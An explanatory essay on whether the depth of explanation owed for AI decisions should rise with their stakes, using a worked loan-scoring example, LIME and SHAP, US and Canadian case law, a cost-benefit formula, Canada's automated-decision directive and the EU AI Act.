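# Should the Depth of Explanation an AI System Owes Scale with the Stakes of Its Decisions?

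## What it means to explain an AI decision

An explanation of an AI decision is an account, given to some person, of why an AI system produced its output, such as why a bank's scoring model turned down a particular loan applicant. As early as the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Most systems now learn their rules from data, often in a form that nobody can read. Lawmakers and regulators have responded by asking for explanations, and in many cases for fuller ones when a wrong decision could do more harm. People disagree about whether explanations should scale with potential harm, and much of the disagreement depends on what an explanation can contain.

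### Four ways to explain one refusal

Suppose the bank's model has three inputs: the applicant's yearly income and total debt, both in thousands of pounds, and the number of payments missed in the past two years. With invented weights, the model computes:

score = 40 + (1 × income) − (0.5 × debt) − (10 × missed payments)

The bank lends to applicants who score 60 points or more. Our applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and has missed one payment, so their score is 40 + 30 − 6 − 10 = 54 and the bank refuses the loan.

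That line of arithmetic is already a very good explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model "is the model itself". Researchers call a model like this inherently interpretable, because a person can follow its whole calculation. The applicant can redo the sum, notice that the missed payment belongs to a former flatmate, or argue that ten points is too much for one late bill.

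The bank could instead offer a feature attribution, which shows how much each input moved the score from a starting point. The starting point is usually the score of the average applicant, which is 70 in this example.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | 30 | 40 | +1 | −10 |
| Debt (£000) | 12 | 10 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −10 | −5 |

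Each effect is the weight times the distance from the average, and together the effects account for the drop from 70 to 54. Income has the largest effect when measured from the average, but a different starting point can give a different, equally correct attribution. Suppose the people who only just qualify, at 60 points, have on average the same £30,000 income, £10,000 of debt and half a missed payment. Measured against them, income explains none of the shortfall, and the missed payment explains five of the six points.

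A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, also using a refused loan as their example. Our applicant would have got the loan with an income of £36,000, with a clean payment record, or by paying off the whole debt. Wachter and colleagues accept that several counterfactuals can hold at once, and they point out that the smallest change is not always the most useful one to report, since some facts are easier to alter than others. The applicant cannot undo a missed payment, for example. The method is attractive to the bank because the bank can change an input, run the model again and report the result without disclosing any weights.

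Last, the bank could send a general description that applies to every applicant. It could say that it scores applicants on income, debt and payment record, that it tested the model on past borrowers, and that a member of staff will review any refusal on request. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates such process-based explanations from outcome-based ones, which give the reasons for a particular result. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* treats both as legitimate. A process-based explanation helps an applicant who wants to know whom to complain to, but it doesn't explain why this particular applicant was six points short.

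### When nobody can read the model

Now suppose the bank replaces its formula with a large neural network, a model that passes the inputs through many layers of small calculations whose weights it has learned from past loans. The bank could still print every multiplication, but the printout would be useless. In *Managing explanations*, a paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) describe hidden layers with thousands of parameters that interact in non-linear ways, and language models with billions. They contrast this with an estimate that people can hold about seven rules in mind. Size isn't the only problem. A missed payment always took ten points off the score under the small formula, but the network might take off two points for one applicant and thirty for another, depending on everything else in the file, so the bank has no single weight to quote.

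The remaining option is post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterward. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known post hoc methods for scoring models. A language model can write a post hoc explanation in fluent prose when asked. For an agent, an AI system that acts over many steps, the closest equivalent to a full calculation is the execution trace, a log of its actions and their results.

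LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), would explain the loan decision roughly as follows. It makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the application, with a little more income or one fewer missed payment, for example, and runs the network on each. It then fits a short formula, like the three-input one above, to the network's answers, counting the copies most like the real application most heavily. The bank reports the formula's weights, which describe how the network behaves for applicants close to this one and may be quite wrong for anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if a model is highly non-linear even among such similar cases, there may be no faithful simple formula.

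SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, extends the attribution table to models whose inputs interact. Suppose the network takes off a further 12 points from anyone who has both a low income and a missed payment. If we start from an applicant with neither and add the low income first, the further deduction appears only when we add the missed payment, so the missed payment is assigned all 12 points. If we add them in the reverse order, the low income is assigned all 12. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each input gets 6. The principle comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other attribution of this additive kind meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the parts must sum to the model's output.

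The exact calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs give eight combinations to try and thirty give more than a billion, so SHAP usually relies on sampling or other shortcuts. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that running approximate SHAP twice on the same refusal, with different random seeds, can identify different inputs as the important ones.

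Financial firms nevertheless use these methods routinely. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a Bank of England survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI applied some explanation method and 64% used SHAP. But 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI they had, largely because they had bought it from third parties.

### Local and global, faithful and plausible

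The LIME formula and the attribution table are both local explanations, meaning they concern one decision. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants. Neither can replace the other. For example, debt could be the most important input across the bank's whole loan book and still have moved this applicant's score by a single point.

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations causes more trouble. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right. Suppose the bank's letter attributes the refusal to the applicant's short time with her employer. She believes it, because she changed jobs in spring and lenders do care about such things, but the model has no input for employment. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out the distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They consider a judge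 who sees a model's prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. The judge would be better off knowing that there was no explanation.

Readers cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning or merely plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness prove that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

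Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so an explanation should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy first among the limitations of SHAP and LIME.

### Who is asking

An explanation's purpose depends on who reads it. The ICO distinguishes between the people a decision affects, the staff who use the system, and the auditors who check it.

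Wachter and colleagues give the affected person, here the loan applicant, three aims: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to find out what would bring a different result next time. A counterfactual serves the last aim best. To contest the refusal, she may need the data the bank held on her, since the flatmate's missed payment would show up there. Martens and colleagues separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy", and no account of the model will answer the second question. A model can predict well from stand-ins for the real causes of default, so she may learn little about her finances from a faithful explanation of her score.

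The overseer is the person who checks, approves or can override the output, here a loan officer. She has to decide, before the letter goes out, whether the model got this case wrong. She might know that the applicant's income is low only because of six months' parental leave. An explanation showing that the score depends on that income figure helps her much more than one showing only that the model is usually right.

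An auditor, whether at the bank or at a regulator, looks for patterns across many decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. The accuracy figure alone would not have exposed this. Some faults also cannot be seen in any single letter. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that tells a woman she would have got the loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller request, and withholds the equally true counterfactual that she would have got it if she were a man. She has no way to find this out, but an auditor who can rerun thousands of applications with the sex changed could detect it.

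### Stakes and depth

The stakes of a decision are how much harm it can do if it is wrong. They depend on how severe, reversible, lasting and widespread that harm is. An applicant wrongly refused a holiday loan can try another lender next week, but one refused a mortgage may lose a house that will not come back on the market. If the fault lies in the model's weights rather than her file, the same error recurs for everyone the bank scores, and modest individual harms can add up to a large one. No formula converts these factors into one another, so any rule that refers to "high stakes" has to decide how to weigh them.

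A rule that ties the depth of explanation to the stakes also has to specify whose harm counts. Firms in the Bank of England survey rated 16% of their AI uses as high in materiality and 62% as low, but materiality there could include the firm's own exposure and solvency. Refusing an application can therefore be immaterial to a bank even when it seriously disrupts the applicant's life.

An explanation is deeper when it is more specific to the case, more complete, more faithful and easier to check. The arithmetic of the three-input model does well on all four counts. A printout of the neural network is complete and faithful, but no applicant could check it. The counterfactual about the £36,000 income is specific, and anyone with access to the model can check it quickly, but it is far from complete.

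An explanation does not have to be long to be good. Martens and colleagues contrast a SHAP printout of the hundred most important inputs with a single sentence telling the applicant that another $200 of income would have been enough. She can use the sentence, but not the printout. Extra words can also do some harm. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from language models now several generations old, with explanations that ran from about nine words to over a hundred. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At every length, they did this only slightly better than chance.

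Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* that when the AI was wrong, people spotted the error an estimated 54% of the time with medium-length outputs, compared with 25% with short ones and 31% with long ones. This evidence is thin because the study had 24 participants and only seven faulty outputs across the three lengths. The difference may be due to the particular questions asked.

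Real depth does not guarantee better judgement either. In *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to accept or challenge credit decisions. Some participants saw only a description of the data available to the algorithm. Others learned more about how it worked, and one group saw the exact rule. On average, participants who learned more about the workings felt more confident but made worse judgements. An exact rule is a deeper explanation by any definition, so only testing can show whether depth helps the reader.

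Under a graded rule, the bank owes the applicant a deeper explanation as the stakes rise, either in steps or continuously. Under a threshold rule, the bank owes the same explanation for every decision above a set level of significance and none for decisions below it. A simple-models rule would bar the bank from making high-stakes decisions with a model that people cannot follow. Under a performance rule, the bank could use any model that has proved accurate and safe enough in testing, and would have to provide that proof instead of an explanation.

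## The case for deeper explanations as stakes rise

The idea behind a graded rule is older than AI. Courts developed it for government officials, who make far more decisions than they could explain in full. Writers on AI later borrowed it and added an argument about costs and benefits.

### Benefits and citizenship

In 1972 a US state agency wrote to tell a disabled worker named Eldridge that his benefits would probably end. The agency gave three reasons: his diabetes was under control, his back no longer restricted him severely, and his emotional problems no longer ruled out all work. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The payments stopped anyway. He sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the cut-off, as the Supreme Court had decided in 1970 for people on welfare.

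In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) wrote for the Court that the protection a person is due depends on three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk that the existing procedure will get the decision wrong, together with the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Eldridge lost. Welfare recipients live on the edge of subsistence, whereas disability benefits are not based on need, and a worker who won his appeal would get full back payment. He stood to lose only his income during the wait, though Powell accepted that the wait exceeded a year. The decision to end benefits also depended mainly on written medical reports, to which a hearing would add little. Hearings for everyone would be expensive, and the money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

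*Mathews* supports scaling protections to the stakes, but the Court applied that scaling to hearings. Eldridge already had a statement of reasons and a chance to answer it, and Powell counted this among the safeguards that made an earlier hearing unnecessary. People who want the same level of explanation for everyone can therefore cite *Mathews* too, because every recipient got reasons and only the more expensive protection, the earlier hearing, depended on the stakes.

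A Canadian case comes closer to the graded rule. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to Russian spies posing as Canadians. In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception for the children of diplomats and other employees of foreign governments. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada found the Registrar's reading of the exception unreasonable because his parents had no diplomatic privileges. The Court also restated what officials owe the people they decide about. When a decision has a severe impact on someone's rights and interests, "the reasons provided to that individual must reflect the stakes". If it threatens a person's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood, the official must explain why it best reflects what the legislature intended. The Court accepted, however, that many decisions require no formal reasons.

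The Court was concerned partly about arbitrary decisions, which do more damage when the consequences are harsh. It also argued that because officials hold extraordinary power over ordinary people, including the most vulnerable, they must show that they have considered and can justify the consequences of their decisions. This second argument would still have some force even if explaining a decision never corrected a mistake.

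The Canadian standard is harder to apply to AI than it looks. The Court required a justification, and most methods for explaining a model produce something else. The attribution table for our loan applicant shows that her income took ten points off her score. It doesn't show that anyone considered what a refusal would do to her, or why the bank's rule is a good one. A bank that wanted to meet the standard would have to supply that justification itself.

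Both cases also concern the state. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, point out that private companies have no general duty to explain themselves. A grocery store, for example, doesn't have to say why it stopped stocking a brand of potato chips. In their account, a duty usually arises when a company has market power or when people have to trust or depend on it.

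### From officials to AI systems

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* that explanations take time and effort that people could spend on something else. New doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced doctors do not, because they make fewer errors and their time is more valuable. The patient may be equally ill in both cases, so how much explanation is worth having depends on more than the stakes.

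"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" finds that society expects an explanation under three conditions: the decision affects someone other than the person who made it, someone can act on the knowledge that it was wrong (by compensating the victim or by deciding better next time), and there is some reason to suspect an error. Each condition is a matter of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. We might demand an explanation on slight evidence of a mistake if the injury was serious and a court could redress it, or for a minor harm if the evidence was strong.

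Existing law only roughly matches the depth of explanation to the stakes. A US judge can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation, but has to explain a criminal sentence. A jury's decision can matter just as much, yet nobody can make the jurors explain it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two common defences of this exemption: jurors who had to answer to the public might give popular but legally wrong verdicts, and challenges to their reasoning would overload the courts and weaken confidence in trials. The first defence doesn't apply to software, which feels no social pressure.

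For now, they recommend that an AI system provide an explanation wherever the law would require one from a human, and no more than that. A company that had to make its toaster explain why the bread was ready might never build a smart toaster. But for loans, they think society might accept a slightly less accurate model so that it can check that the model does not discriminate.

The European Commission's expert group on AI put the principle more directly in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), where it calls the need for explanation "highly dependent on the context and the severity of the consequences" if an output is wrong. Beaudouin and colleagues quote this sentence and read it as a sliding scale. Investigators of a serious accident need a detailed explanation because it could establish who was responsible and prevent the next accident, while someone who wonders why Netflix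 suggested a series needs very little explanation.

Potential harm is only one of four factors in their method, however. The others are who will receive the explanation, what the law requires, and whether the system needs explanations to work at all, for example to pass a safety certification. The recipient matters most when time is short. If a partly automated car fails to notice a cyclist, the driver needs to know only that the car has not detected him and that she must take over. The stakes are the same for engineers who investigate a crash afterwards, but they need a record of every part of the car's decision. An expert radiologist might need less explanation than a novice because she already recognises the cases in which the software tends to go wrong.

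On this view, higher stakes justify putting more effort into explanation, and some of that effort should go into records and audits that the affected person never reads. This answers the common complaint that graded rules would overwhelm people with detail whenever a decision is serious.

Beaudouin and colleagues also list seven kinds of cost. A company has to design the explanation method and store records of decisions. It may have to accept a less accurate model. It may also have to reveal trade secrets, an issue the EU's top court considered in a case involving the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet. Explanations can help fraudsters avoid detection and can delay new products. They also limit the company's later decisions, since giving a reason in one case implicitly commits the company to applying it in future cases. Beaudouin and colleagues would choose the explanation with the largest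 benefit to society after subtracting all these costs.

### The argument as a formula

None of these authors writes the argument as an equation, and Beaudouin and colleagues suggest rating costs as low, medium or high where nobody can put a figure on them. But a simple formula, offered here purely as an illustration, makes the assumptions easier to see. An explanation is worth giving when

p × d × H > c

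Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, d is the share of wrong decisions corrected because of the explanation, H is the harm each correction prevents, and c is the cost of the explanation. Suppose 5% of decisions are wrong, and a short explanation costs €5 and leads to a fifth of the wrong ones being corrected. Then p × d is 0.01, and the explanation is worth giving when H is above €500.

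Now suppose a deeper explanation gets 30% of the errors corrected and costs €25. It prevents an extra 0.05 × 0.1 × H, or 0.005 × H, in expected harm and costs an extra €20. The extra depth is therefore worth its cost when H is above €4,000. The table shows the expected benefit minus the cost, per decision, at three levels of harm.

| Harm of a wrong decision | Short explanation | Deeper explanation | Best choice |
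|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | −€3 | −€22 | No explanation |
| €2,000 | €15 | €5 | Short |
| €20,000 | €195 | €275 | Deeper |

This is a graded rule with two steps, and it follows only from the aim of spending money where it prevents the most harm. A threshold rule that gave everyone above €500 the short explanation would give too little to a person facing a €20,000 loss, and one that required the deeper explanation for all of them would waste money on most of the smaller cases.

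The argument depends on d. If the deeper explanation gets no more errors corrected than the short one, the additional harm it prevents is 0.05 × 0 × H, which is zero however large H is, and the extra €20 is wasted. If it gets fewer corrected, the loss grows with the stakes. At a harm of €20,000, a fall in d from 0.2 to 0.15 would cost €50 per decision, on top of the €20. The credit experiment by Belton and colleagues suggests that such a fall could happen.

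An explanation also can't lead to a correction if nobody can act on it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argue that without any recourse for the harm, there is no justification for the cost of explaining. If a bank sends good explanations but ignores every appeal, d is zero for its applicants. Timing matters for the same reason. Eldridge could have recovered his lost income through back payments, so an explanation that led to a correction a year late would still have helped him a lot, but a late correction helps much less when someone has already lost a house.

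The value of p is also open to argument. The parties in *Mathews* quoted reversal rates from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those that claimants took to the later stages of appeal. Powell gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove an earlier mistake. If we nevertheless use them as error rates in the formula, the same short explanation becomes worth giving at about €760 with the lower rate and about €43 with the higher one.

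The downside of a deeper explanation can also rise with the stakes, which is a more serious problem for the graded view. Suppose the bank can provide the deeper explanation only by switching to a simpler model that is wrong 6% of the time instead of 5%. After corrections, 4% of all decisions stay wrong with the short explanation and 4.2% with the deeper one. The deeper explanation now does more harm than good at every level of H, and the net harm grows as H does.

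Beaudouin and colleagues give a real example of this trade-off. They cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of world GDP and that the authorities seize less than 1% of them, and they report that banks name explainability as one reason for not using better detection software. They argue that each case needs its own comparison of costs and benefits, even when the stakes are high. That is sensible, but it makes "deeper as stakes rise" at most a default, which holds when the deeper explanation corrects more errors and does not make the model much worse.

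Some systems are unacceptable however well they are explained. In *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification*, Corrêa and Mönig (2024) link the rigour of their requirements, including explainability, to the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. The only requirement they suggest for a system at the "unacceptable" level is to shut it down.

### Small harms and late surprises

A formula applied to one decision at a time can miss a large harm spread in small amounts across many people. Suppose an insurer's model makes a million pricing decisions a year and overcharges 5% of customers by €20 each. An explanation to each customer would prevent 20 cents of expected harm at a cost of €5, so under the formula nobody would get one, even though the customers lose €1 million in total.

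Defenders of the graded view can reply that stakes include the number of people affected, and that the insurer should explain the model once, to an auditor, instead of explaining a million prices. If that explanation cost €100,000 and led to the correction of a fifth of the overcharges, it would save €200,000 in the first year. Beaudouin and colleagues allow for this, since they think the detail of a global explanation should also depend on the risk. They mention a 2019 US bill that would have required companies holding personal data on more than a million consumers to assess certain high-risk algorithms.

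This reply works well for the total harm but less well for a customer who wants to know about her own bill, since she may still get no explanation.

The stakes are also often impossible to know when the system makes its decision. An automated refusal may look trivial until the applicant misses a deadline because of it. We can usually ask a human decision-maker for an explanation later, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that an AI system does not keep what it would need for a later explanation unless it is designed to. They recommend storing data from every decision so that investigators can reconstruct and test it if necessary. The full explanation can then wait until somebody knows how much harm was done.

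This is probably the best answer available, but it has gaps. An investigator cannot tell whether a model used a stand-in for age if the records never included anyone's age. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts already have ways to deal with missing evidence, such as drawing conclusions against the party that should have kept it.

Storage also costs money for every decision, including the millions that nobody will ever question. If storage costs €0.10 per decision and one decision in a thousand later needs an explanation, it adds €100 to the cost of each explanation. Privacy law also limits storage. Beaudouin and colleagues describe automated border gates at European airports that, for data protection reasons, generally should not store why a traveller's face failed to match the passport, so a traveller wrongly turned back has no way to learn what happened.

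### Who rates the stakes

The organisation that uses an AI system usually knows most about it and pays for the explanations, while most of the harm from a wrong decision falls on others. In the example above, a lender saves €20 per decision, or €2 million over 100,000 decisions, by claiming that the harm is just under €4,000. It could understate the harm without being dishonest if it rates the stakes partly by its own exposure, as firms in the Bank of England's survey could.

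Beaudouin and colleagues propose that an outside body check the rating. They borrow a procedure from the regulation of offshore oil rigs, in which the operator lists everything that could go wrong, estimates the severity and probability of each harm, and says how it will reduce the risks. An independent regulator then tests the assessment and can demand improvements. The operator must follow the final version, and the regulator can audit the system and punish violations. But Beaudouin and colleagues accept that less risky systems may need only an internal committee. If the operator decides which systems are less risky, it can avoid the outside check by giving its system a low initial rating.

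Another remedy is to reduce the advantage of a low risk rating. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, supports matching accountability duties in general to risk. It reports one commenter's proposal for a "baseline plus" system, in which every AI system has some duties and higher-risk systems have more. Applied to explanations, this would give even an applicant whose case was badly misclassified some explanation. A higher baseline would leave less to gain from a low rating, but a high enough baseline would mean that everyone was owed the same depth of explanation, whatever the stakes.

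Lawmakers can also take the choice away from the operator by fixing the stakes for a whole class of decisions, or by prescribing how to assess them, as Canada's directive on automated decisions does for federal departments. Powell defended rules for whole classes in *Mathews*, writing that procedure should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Such rules are harder to evade and avoid the work of rating every case, but they disadvantage people in unusual circumstances. According to 1965 figures before the Court, the families of disabled workers had an average of $4,862 in cash and other liquid assets, but a median of only $940. A year without benefits would have been far worse for many of them than for a family with average assets.

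Courts can catch some of these cases afterwards. In Canada, a judge who reviews an official's reasons can decide that they did not reflect the stakes, regardless of how the official judged them. This protects only people who go to court. Someone who received a thin explanation because an operator rated her case as minor has little information with which to show that it was not.

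## How existing rules tie explanation to levels of risk

Canada's federal government has gone further than most in writing rules that tie the depth of explanation to the stakes of a decision. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and binds federal departments whenever software makes or supports a decision about a client's legal rights, privileges or interests, whether the software is a neural network or a fixed list of rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for the rest of the government, maintains the directive. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) gives examples of such decisions, including who qualifies for a benefit, who may enter the country and which drugs may go on sale.

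### From answers to a level

Before using such a system, a department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions that add points for risk, up to a maximum of 169. Questions about the data account for up to 55 points and questions about the decision's impact for up to 52. The remaining 62 come from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system is assigned. The last two columns of the table follow the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

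| Level | Score | Likely impact of the decision | Explanation | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | General account on a public website | System may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible, short-term | General account, plus an individual one with each refusal | System may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse, ongoing | Same as Level II | A human must decide |
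| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible, perpetual | Same as Level II | A human must decide |

The general account covers the system's role, data, criteria and output, and the main factors behind common results. It resembles the process-based letter that the bank in our loan example could send to every applicant. From Level II upward, the department must also write to the client whenever it refuses a benefit or service or takes regulatory action. This individual account must include "a justification of the administrative decision", which the Supreme Court of Canada also required in *Vavilov*. The directive adds to existing legal duties, so a Level I rating does not excuse a department from the *Vavilov* standard.

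Although the directive has four levels, its explanation duty has only two steps. A client who loses a small benefit for a month and one who suffers permanent harm are entitled to the same kind of explanation. Above Level II, the directive adds protection through stricter outside review, a human who makes the final decision, and approval by the department's top official or, at Level IV, by the Treasury Board. This fits the view of Beaudouin and colleagues that some of the extra effort when stakes are high should go into checks that the affected person never reads.

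The score also measures things other than stakes. A department that gave the highest-scoring answer to every question about the decision and its impact, but scored nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. The refused client would get an individual explanation, but no human would have to make the decision. A real system would score some points in other areas, but it would need about 26 of them to reach Level III.

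There is some reason to ask about data as well as impact, because a system that merges records from several sources has more chances to go wrong. The data questions partly capture p, the chance of error in the previous section's formula, and the impact questions capture H, the harm. But the questionnaire adds the two where the formula multiplies them, so a good score for tidy data can offset a bad score for a very grave decision.

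Departments can also lower their risk score by answering another 41 questions, which award up to 77 points for consultations and safeguards. A department that earns at least 80% of those points may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 45 risk points is at 27%, just inside Level II. After the deduction it has about 38 points, or 23%, and drops to Level I, where the department no longer has to give refused clients an individual explanation. One of the safeguards is the ability to produce reasons, so a department could get credit for a system that can explain its decisions and use that credit to avoid having to send clients the explanations.

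The instructions for uncertain answers are harder to defend. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to choose the option with the lowest score, so a department that knows less about its system may have to explain less.

### A backlog of benefit claims

Employment and Social Development Canada runs the country's employment insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, such as a late record from an employer, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. This happens about 300,000 times a year, and it happened more than 1.7 million times a year during the pandemic. The department trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It planned to close the "no change" files and assign the others to officers.

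The published Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give the model 30 points for risk.

| The department's answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, service would be late or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system supports an officer instead of replacing one | 2 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
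| Little or no impact on rights, dignity, health, finances or the environment | 5 |
| Data: personal information, several sources, links to other systems, and so on | 18 |

An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's tool had a maximum of 126 points and question areas that closely match those on this form. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, just inside Level I. The department scored 29 of the 46 points for safeguards, too few for the deduction, but its score was already in Level I without it.

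At Level I, the department only had to publish a general account, and did not have to post a notice that it was using the system. It promised random spot checks and said officers would do the recalculation if a client asked about a file. But a claimant who doesn't know a model has closed her file has little reason to ask.

Employment and Social Development Canada also published an assessment of a very similar model, which the same analyst had completed on an earlier version of the form. That model scored lower, at 27 points, but was rated Level II, which required the department to explain every denial. The analyst had answered that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny, which added three points, and that the system would replace a human decision. For the 30-point model, the analyst answered that there was no intense scrutiny and that the system would only support an officer.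 If the scrutiny answer was still worth three points, changing it would have raised that model's score to 33, or 26%, and moved it into Level II. Whether claimants were owed an individual explanation therefore depended on a judgement about publicity, which doesn't affect how much a claimant loses.

The Level II assessment estimates that a claimant whose file is wrongly closed loses a median of $300 and an average of $900. It also reports that about 10% of recalculations change the benefit and that the model identifies "no change" claims with 90% accuracy. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret. If it means that 90% of the files the model marked "no change" really had none, the model did no better than closing files at random, because about 90% of all files had no change anyway. If it means that the model found 90% of the unchanged files, the figure doesn't show how many claimants lost money.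 One more sentence explaining which was meant would have made the published account much easier to check.

In both assessments, the department answered that its process would not be difficult to interpret or explain, but also that the system could not produce reasons for its decisions and that its audit trail could not help in writing a statement of reasons. These answers can be consistent, since staff might understand the general method without knowing why it sorted a particular file as it did. At Level II, however, an officer would have had to write that explanation without any reasons from the system.

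Departments are asked on the form to justify their impact ratings. To explain why the Level I model would have little or no impact on people's rights, the department wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers focus on critical tasks. It repeated this paragraph in its answers about dignity and privacy and about how long the effects would last. Because the answers are published, outsiders can at least notice this.

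### Trying to define "meaningful"

The most direct official criticism came from the Secretariat's own staff. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies found the directive's approach to explanation lacking because nobody had defined a "meaningful explanation". They wrote the review to support consultations, and it does not represent the government's official view. At the time, the Level II duty was a single sentence telling departments to provide a meaningful explanation with any denial, as the form for the Level II model shows.

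Bitar and colleagues also found that departments had published only five assessments since the directive took effect. They gave possible reasons: the directive applied only to systems that departments built or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had diverted staff, and some institutions may not have known about it. The Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action.

The government amended the directive in April 2023 to list the topics that explanations at each level must cover, including the data, the criteria and the principal factors. This fixed part of the problem, but the lists set no standard for how specific an explanation must be. They also include no test of whether the "principal factors" in the letter are the ones that produced the output, so a department could cover every topic with an account that is merely plausible.

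In November 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed keeping the two steps but requiring more explanation at the second. Departments would have to tell the client how the system reached its output, with details such as the decision tree, the scoring or the weights of certain factors, and how officers had used that output. They would have to post a notice even at Level I, which would have helped the claimants in the insurance example.

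Amendments followed on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes them as increasing the transparency of systems and their impacts, strengthening senior officials' accountability and improving testing and monitoring. The summary is too general to show how much of the proposed wording on explanations was adopted. The government also revised the questionnaire, adding more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts.

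The fourth review also addressed compliance. The Secretariat proposed that a senior official in each department sign a summary showing that a system meets the directive, and that it publish a yearly overview itself. These changes would link each rating to a named official, but departments would still rate their own systems.

### The European Union's list of uses

The EU's AI Act sorts AI by its use rather than by a points system. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires people who offer chatbots or publish deepfakes to disclose that AI is involved. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and leaves most other systems alone. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs a safety assessment, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, access to public benefits, asylum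 decisions, and scoring people's creditworthiness.

The loan model from our running example would therefore be high-risk whether the applicant wanted £500 for a holiday or £200,000 for a house. Classifying systems by use is simpler than the Canadian questionnaire and leaves less to the bank's judgement, but it ignores differences in stakes within each use.

Article 13 contains the main explanation duty for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. Both duties serve the deployer, so they would help the loan officer decide whether to trust a score of 54 but would give the applicant nothing directly. Article 86 gives some affected people a separate right to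 an explanation. Article 13 calls for an "appropriate type and degree" of transparency, so providers may give more where the danger is greater, but the law sets no further levels above the high-risk threshold.

A provider can escape these duties through Article 6(3). Even if a use appears in Annex III, the system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. This applies if the system only:

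- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves work that a human has already finished;
- looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions without replacing the human assessment; or
- prepares the ground for an assessment.

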